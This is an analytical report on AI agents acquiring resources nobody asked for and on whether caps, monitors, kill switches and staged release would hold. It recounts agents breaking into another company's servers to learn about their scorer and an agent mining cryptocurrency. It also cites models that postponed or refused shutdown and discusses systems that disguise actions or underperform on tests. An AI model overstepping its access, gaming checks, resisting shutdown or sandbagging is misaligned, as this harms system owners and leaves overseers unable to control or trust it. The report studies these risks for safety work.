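|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
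| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords in general | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 agents broke into another company's servers mainly to understand the scorer, the program that decided whether an agent had passed. About 30 did so mainly to find solutions or earlier records. The agents had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they broke in because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found those answers.

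These counts are uncertain because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack, for the analysis and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 7% of the records also contained small false entries that agents had created as experiments.

### Three explanations for unrequested acquisition

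An agent might acquire resources because of a fault, without any goal that they serve. The DN42 agent's duplicate servers appear to be an example, since submitting the same template again did nothing for the scan. An agent might also acquire resources only to complete its current task. Or it might have a lasting drive for resources, which would appear across many tasks and continue after each one ended.

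The Hugging Face incident mostly fits short-term pursuit. Faults in the test contributed, since OpenAI had accidentally given agents impossible tasks and had failed to isolate them. But many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway, so it wasn't just a malfunction. One forum commenter, responding to an investigator's post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete the task.

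Some evidence also counts against a lasting drive to acquire resources. One of the main coordinating agents seemed to lose interest in the attack when others found no connection between Hugging Face's servers and the test. Some agents ended their own runs to collect information for the others, and one with a very large budget left agreed to do the same. An agent that wanted resources for itself would have had a reason to keep going.

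The agents' own tasks don't explain all of their behavior, however. Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help them, and two-thirds of the agents in the sample showed a general interest in infrastructure or passwords. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration, which may explain the sharing. The interest in passwords is close to what Omohundro predicted. But it lasted for days and served a particular test, so it is weak evidence that the models would gather resources whatever they were doing.

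### Evidence that would tell them apart

An evaluator could change one condition at a time and see whether the acquisition stops.

| Change | If it is a fault | If it is short-term pursuit | If it is a lasting drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the task easy | It continues if the trigger is still there | It mostly stops | It continues |
| Offer resources that can't help with the task | The agent takes them only by accident | The agent ignores them | The agent takes them |
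| Tell the agent that the task is over | It may carry on repeating a step | The agent stops acquiring and has no use for what it has | The agent tries to keep what it has |
| Try many different tasks | It appears with a particular tool or setting | It appears where resources help | It appears in most tasks |

For example, the evaluator could give the laboratory agent a simulation that one machine can finish in an hour, along with a free quota of twenty machines. If the agent rents one machine and returns it, but rents twenty when the deadline is tight, it is probably renting machines to complete the task. If it also collects machines while translating a letter, a fault or a lasting drive to acquire resources is more likely. Repairing any faulty tool and repeating the test would help distinguish those two.

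An agent that recognised one of these tests could return the machines and behave differently elsewhere, so records from real use and evidence about training also matter. If a developer retrains the model without the tasks that rewarded collecting passwords and the behaviour disappears, it was probably a habit learned from those tasks.

METR wants investigations of such incidents to find out whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training caused their behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Both questions were outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, as was whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

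ROME's cryptocurrency mining is harder to classify because it didn't help with the agent's tasks. Evidence that the agent tried to keep or spend the coins would suggest a lasting drive to acquire resources. If it started the mining program and then ignored the proceeds, it was more likely repeating a habit copied from training data.

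## Whether these safeguards would hold for far more capable systems

A firewall exposed ROME's cryptocurrency mining because the traffic looked suspicious. A far more capable system seeking the same computing power might be able to disguise its traffic. Researchers disagree about whether such systems would seek resources without being told to, but one that did could break the assumptions behind caps, monitoring, kill switches and staged release.

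| Safeguard | What it assumes | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | The operator counts every resource | The system earns money or opens accounts that nobody meters |
| Monitoring | People or programs can read the system's behaviour | The system disguises what it is doing |
| Kill switch | The system neither prevents a shutdown nor outlasts it | The system disables the switch or runs a copy elsewhere |
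| Staged rollout | Early behaviour predicts later behaviour, and early failures are survivable | The system behaves well until it has more access, or its first failure is irreversible |

### The off-switch game

A kill switch is more reliable if the system has no reason to disable it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a system could have a reason to leave the switch alone if it is uncertain about what people want. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but doesn't know how much the human would value the action.

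Suppose the laboratory agent is considering renting twenty machines. It estimates a 70% chance that they are worth +10 to the operator and a 30% chance that they are worth −20. The average value of renting them at once is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.

If the agent asks an operator who knows the right answer, she approves the rental when it is good and stops the agent when it is bad. The average value is then

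0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The agent gets a value of 0 from switching itself off, so asking the operator is its best option. The agent benefits from a working off-switch because the operator uses it only when stopping is better by the agent's own measure.

Real operators make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−20) × e = 7 − 13e.

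This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%, so even an operator who is wrong a third of the time is worth asking. But the margin shrinks as the agent becomes more certain that the rental is good.

| Agent's estimate that the rental is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect operator | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
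| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain the rental is good learns nothing from the operator's answer. Asking a perfect operator makes no difference, and asking a fallible one loses 10e on average because any refusal would be a mistake. Acting without asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. But acting without asking is dangerous when the agent is certain and wrong.

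### Where the argument can fail

In the model, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what the human wants from that source, and then decide what to do. If the laboratory agent could find the right answer in the operator's email, reading it would be worth 7, compared with 5.7 for asking an operator who errs 10% of the time.

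The agent may also know things the operator doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that, in this case, even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, the agent might know that the current machine is about to fail, while the operator sees only the price of a new one and refuses to buy it. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a far more capable system would often know more than its operator.

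*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that the agent might misunderstand the answer. In its example, an assistant could book a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. By the same arithmetic as before, a chance of just over 1% of mishearing the answer would cancel the advantage of asking. Neth also points out that some agents might not value learning at all. For instance, an agent designed to give extra weight to worst cases may avoid evidence because it could be misleading.

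Designers cannot solve this by making an agent as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Today's agents don't clearly work like the robot in the model either. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to the robot's decision rules. Developers can instead train a language model to accept shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that this could plausibly make deference stable, but leaves open whether that deference would carry over to situations unlike those in training.

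### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite incentives to resist. They studied a simple version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. Its objective should give it reasons to:

- shut down when someone presses the button
- not prevent anyone from pressing it
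- not cause anyone to press it
- create only sub-agents that also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down once someone has pressed the button. Suppose the laboratory agent earns 10 points for finishing its work. There is a 50% chance that the operator will press the button, but the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90% by giving up one point of its normal reward.

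| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent does best by preventing shutdown, and if it is too high, by provoking it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the reward equal to what the agent could otherwise earn removes both incentives in this case, but the designer has to know that amount in advance. An agent that is indifferent to the shutdown button also has no reason to repair it if it breaks.

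Soares and colleagues are sceptical of adding penalties for resistance, because the agent would still have reason to look for forms of resistance the penalties don't cover. None of the proposals they examine meets all five requirements, and they describe the problem as "wide-open".

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied the narrower problem that an agent may learn from experience to avoid interruptions. Suppose a method of working earns 10 points if uninterrupted, but a supervisor interrupts it half the time and the agent then earns nothing. An agent that learns from the points it actually received values the method at 5. It will prefer a method worth 8 that is never interrupted, even if the only reason is that the supervisor can't see it.

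Orseau and Armstrong proved that some training methods don't teach an agent to avoid interruption. Q-learning values an action by the best result that could follow, so an interruption doesn't lower the action's estimated value. Sarsa, a similar method that uses the action the agent took next, needs only a small change to achieve this. These proofs concern what an agent learns from being interrupted, but a language model may have learned about shutdown from text before anyone interrupts it.

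### No preference for longer runs

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that agents meeting some seemingly innocent conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. The basic reason is that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to make its preferred outcome more likely.

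Thornley proposes removing that preference, so that the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, the laboratory agent would prefer a 10-hour run that finishes eight simulations to one that finishes five, but it would have no preference between a 10-hour run and a 20-hour run. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* explains that the agent would then have no reason to spend resources on making its run longer.

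Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* by training small game-playing agents and four language models. The reward encouraged them to vary how long they ran while doing well at whatever length they chose. In a new setting where the language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened, this training reduced the share of answers in which they chose to pay by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary training. This is encouraging, but answering questions about paying to influence shutdown is much simpler than carrying out a long run with a cloud account.

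Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that longer runs are often better. In one small game, an agent can collect more coins by pressing a button that extends play from two steps to five. An agent trained to be neutral about length presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps offer. Cullen and colleagues' usefulness score doesn't count this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for the length it chose. The game-playing agents' scores on this measure, 11% to 17% higher than those of ordinary agents, therefore don't answer the objection. The loss should be small if the operator sets the length of each run and the agent has little chance to change it.

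*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the separate concern that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as a certainty. The agent might therefore spend money preparing for a long run that is extremely unlikely.

Thorstad also doubts that shutdown would be hard when it matters most, because an agent that cares about people's wishes would treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing is dangerous, much as in the off-switch game. He argues that the theorems do not support predictions of catastrophe without further assumptions about what agents would believe and care about. This is a good criticism of those predictions, but runaway resource use requires much less, since an agent that delays its shutdown by a few hours can be expensive. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues found in *ShutdownMod* (2026) that some tested models postponed or refused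 shutdown requests, or carried on with the task.

### Limits set by cloud providers and chips

An operator's cap doesn't cover an account the operator doesn't know about. Limits set by cloud providers or built into chips might, since a system that moves elsewhere still needs computers.

Cloud providers already count machine-hours for billing. Governments can also require companies to report very large uses of computing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The laboratory agent would not reach a threshold that high, because twenty chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 160 years to perform that many operations.

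A chip could also enforce a limit itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that shut down or slow severely once they use up a fixed budget of operations, until an outside authority renews it. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), the authority signs a licence that contains a budget and an expiry date, and the chip checks its use against the licence without needing a network connection. This applies the expiring permissions described earlier to hardware.

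*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme in which a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. Twenty such chips together would do a fifth of the work of one chip at normal performance.

Licences would be a slow way to stop a runaway agent. If each licence lasted 30 days and the authority decided at a random moment not to renew them, the chips would run for another 15 days on average. Renting twenty machines at $2 an hour each would cost $14,400 in that time. Because a licence authorises a chip rather than the agent using it, an agent that rented licensed machines with a stolen password could also use them normally.

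Most of these hardware safeguards are still proposals. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that the enforcement mechanisms are largely policy ideas rather than designs engineers could build, and proposes a way to slow chips gradually instead of switching them on or off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes limits on the size of computing clusters as feasible in the near term if they are outside the chip, but speculative if they are built into it. New chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a large share of the world's computing power would remain outside any such system during that transition.

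Even with better hardware, a reporting threshold based on computation could miss models as training becomes more efficient. If a new training method needs only a tenth of the computation, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵ and no longer reaches the threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many more ordinary projects.

A customer could also split a job among eleven providers, each handling less than a tenth of it. Nobody would see the total without combining the providers' records. Training a large model is harder to split this way than running many separate agents, because the chips used in training have to exchange a lot of data. A runaway is more likely to involve separate agents than training.

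Combining records raises a privacy problem. A provider that sees only a customer's machine-hours learns little about the customer's work, but it can't tell a drug company's planned screening of compounds from a runaway AI system. To tell them apart, it would have to know what the company was running, which may be a trade secret.

Chip licences would also concentrate power. *Resourced Authority* observes that whoever holds the key for signing licences holds the authority, and suggests options such as dividing the key among several parties. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that rules applying equally to everyone make it harder to target a particular company, whereas a regulator could do so with individual licences. The key would also be a valuable target for attackers, including a capable AI system, which could use a copy to renew its own licences.

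### Monitoring a system that hides its actions

Monitoring becomes harder if a system conceals what it is doing. In the earlier example, a second monitor greatly reduced false alarms because its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If both monitors use the same model, a method of concealment that gets past one will probably get past the other. Two such monitors might each catch 95% of ordinary runaways but both miss every runaway that uses that method.

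METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make such deployments highly robust against security and monitoring, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

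The finding predates the Hugging Face incident, and the companies could redact their confidential information or withdraw from the assessment without METR announcing it. It is still useful evidence because METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and could publish its conclusions without their approval.

### Capability thresholds as conditions for release

Staged rollout has a similar weakness. The rule that n clean runs put the failure rate below about 3/n assumes that runs after release resemble the test runs. Soares and colleagues mention that an agent might follow its programmers' wishes only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. For such an agent, 30,000 clean runs with limited access would be little evidence of how it would behave with more.

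Staged release also requires that the operator can recover from the failures each stage reveals. If a fault causes three failures that cost $20 each, the operator loses only $60 in discovering it. But if one of those failures starts a copy of the system that nobody can find, the operator discovers the fault too late to contain the copy.

Developers' safety frameworks are partly meant to avoid this. Developers test whether a model is capable of harmful behaviour, rather than waiting for it to happen, and make release depend on the result, as OpenAI does with its High and Critical levels.

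The same method could apply to resource acquisition. A developer might, for example, adopt these conditions.

| If tests show that the model can | Before release, the developer must |
|---|---|
| Open and pay for a cloud account without help | Block new accounts and cap the number of servers |
| Keep a copy of its program running for a week | Show in a drill that staff can find and stop every copy |
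| Evade the monitors in 1% of attempts | Build monitors that catch those attempts and repeat the test |

Existing frameworks mostly focus on other dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It listed a model's ability to copy and sustain itself only as a research area.

Thresholds have to leave time to prepare. If an ability doubles every d months and the safeguards take m months to build, work on them should start when the ability reaches 2^(−m/d) of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every four months and the safeguards take six months, that is about 35%. A developer that waited until 80% would have a little over a month to build them.

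The method also depends on tests measuring what a model can do. A weak test can miss an ability, and a model that deliberately performed badly could stay below every threshold. The developer usually chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Useful practice or false confidence

One view is that today's engineering is good preparation for more capable systems. An operator who can't find the servers an invoice agent has rented is unlikely to find servers that a more capable system is hiding. Working on ordinary runaways also exposes mistakes while they still do little harm. For example, OpenAI learned from one incident that its automatic stop could fail, but someone could still end that incident by hand.

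Some of these methods should also work on far more capable systems because they don't require the AI to cooperate. A cloud provider will reject an expired password whatever the agent is trying to do. The main difficulty is making sure the agent has no other way in.

The opposing view is that success with today's agents breeds false confidence. Stopping 1,000 retry loops doesn't show that a cap would stop an agent trying to get around it. Soares and colleagues argue that it seems unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, because a smarter system may find a way around limits that looked secure.

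Combining safeguards can add to this false confidence. Suppose a cap, a monitor and a kill switch each fail in one case in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one case in 1,000. But if one administrator password controls all three and a capable system steals it in one case in 50, they fail together at least 20 times as often.

Confidence in good caps and fast alarms can also lead operators to release new versions sooner and give agents more access, which is reasonable when the main danger is a runaway loop that wastes $20. But if a company gives a far more capable system control of its cloud accounts because the safeguards worked on weaker systems, the safeguards could increase the total risk.

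The case for practising with these safeguards now is strongest for limits that an outside party enforces, such as quotas and expiring credentials, and weakest for monitoring and staged rollout, where a system may behave well in order to deceive. Developers can reduce the risk of false confidence by testing safeguards against capable models told to defeat them, as OpenAI did during its September pause when teams of agents found ways out of its research environments. There is better evidence for a cap that survives such a test than for one that has only stopped accidental loops, though a more capable model could still find a way around it.
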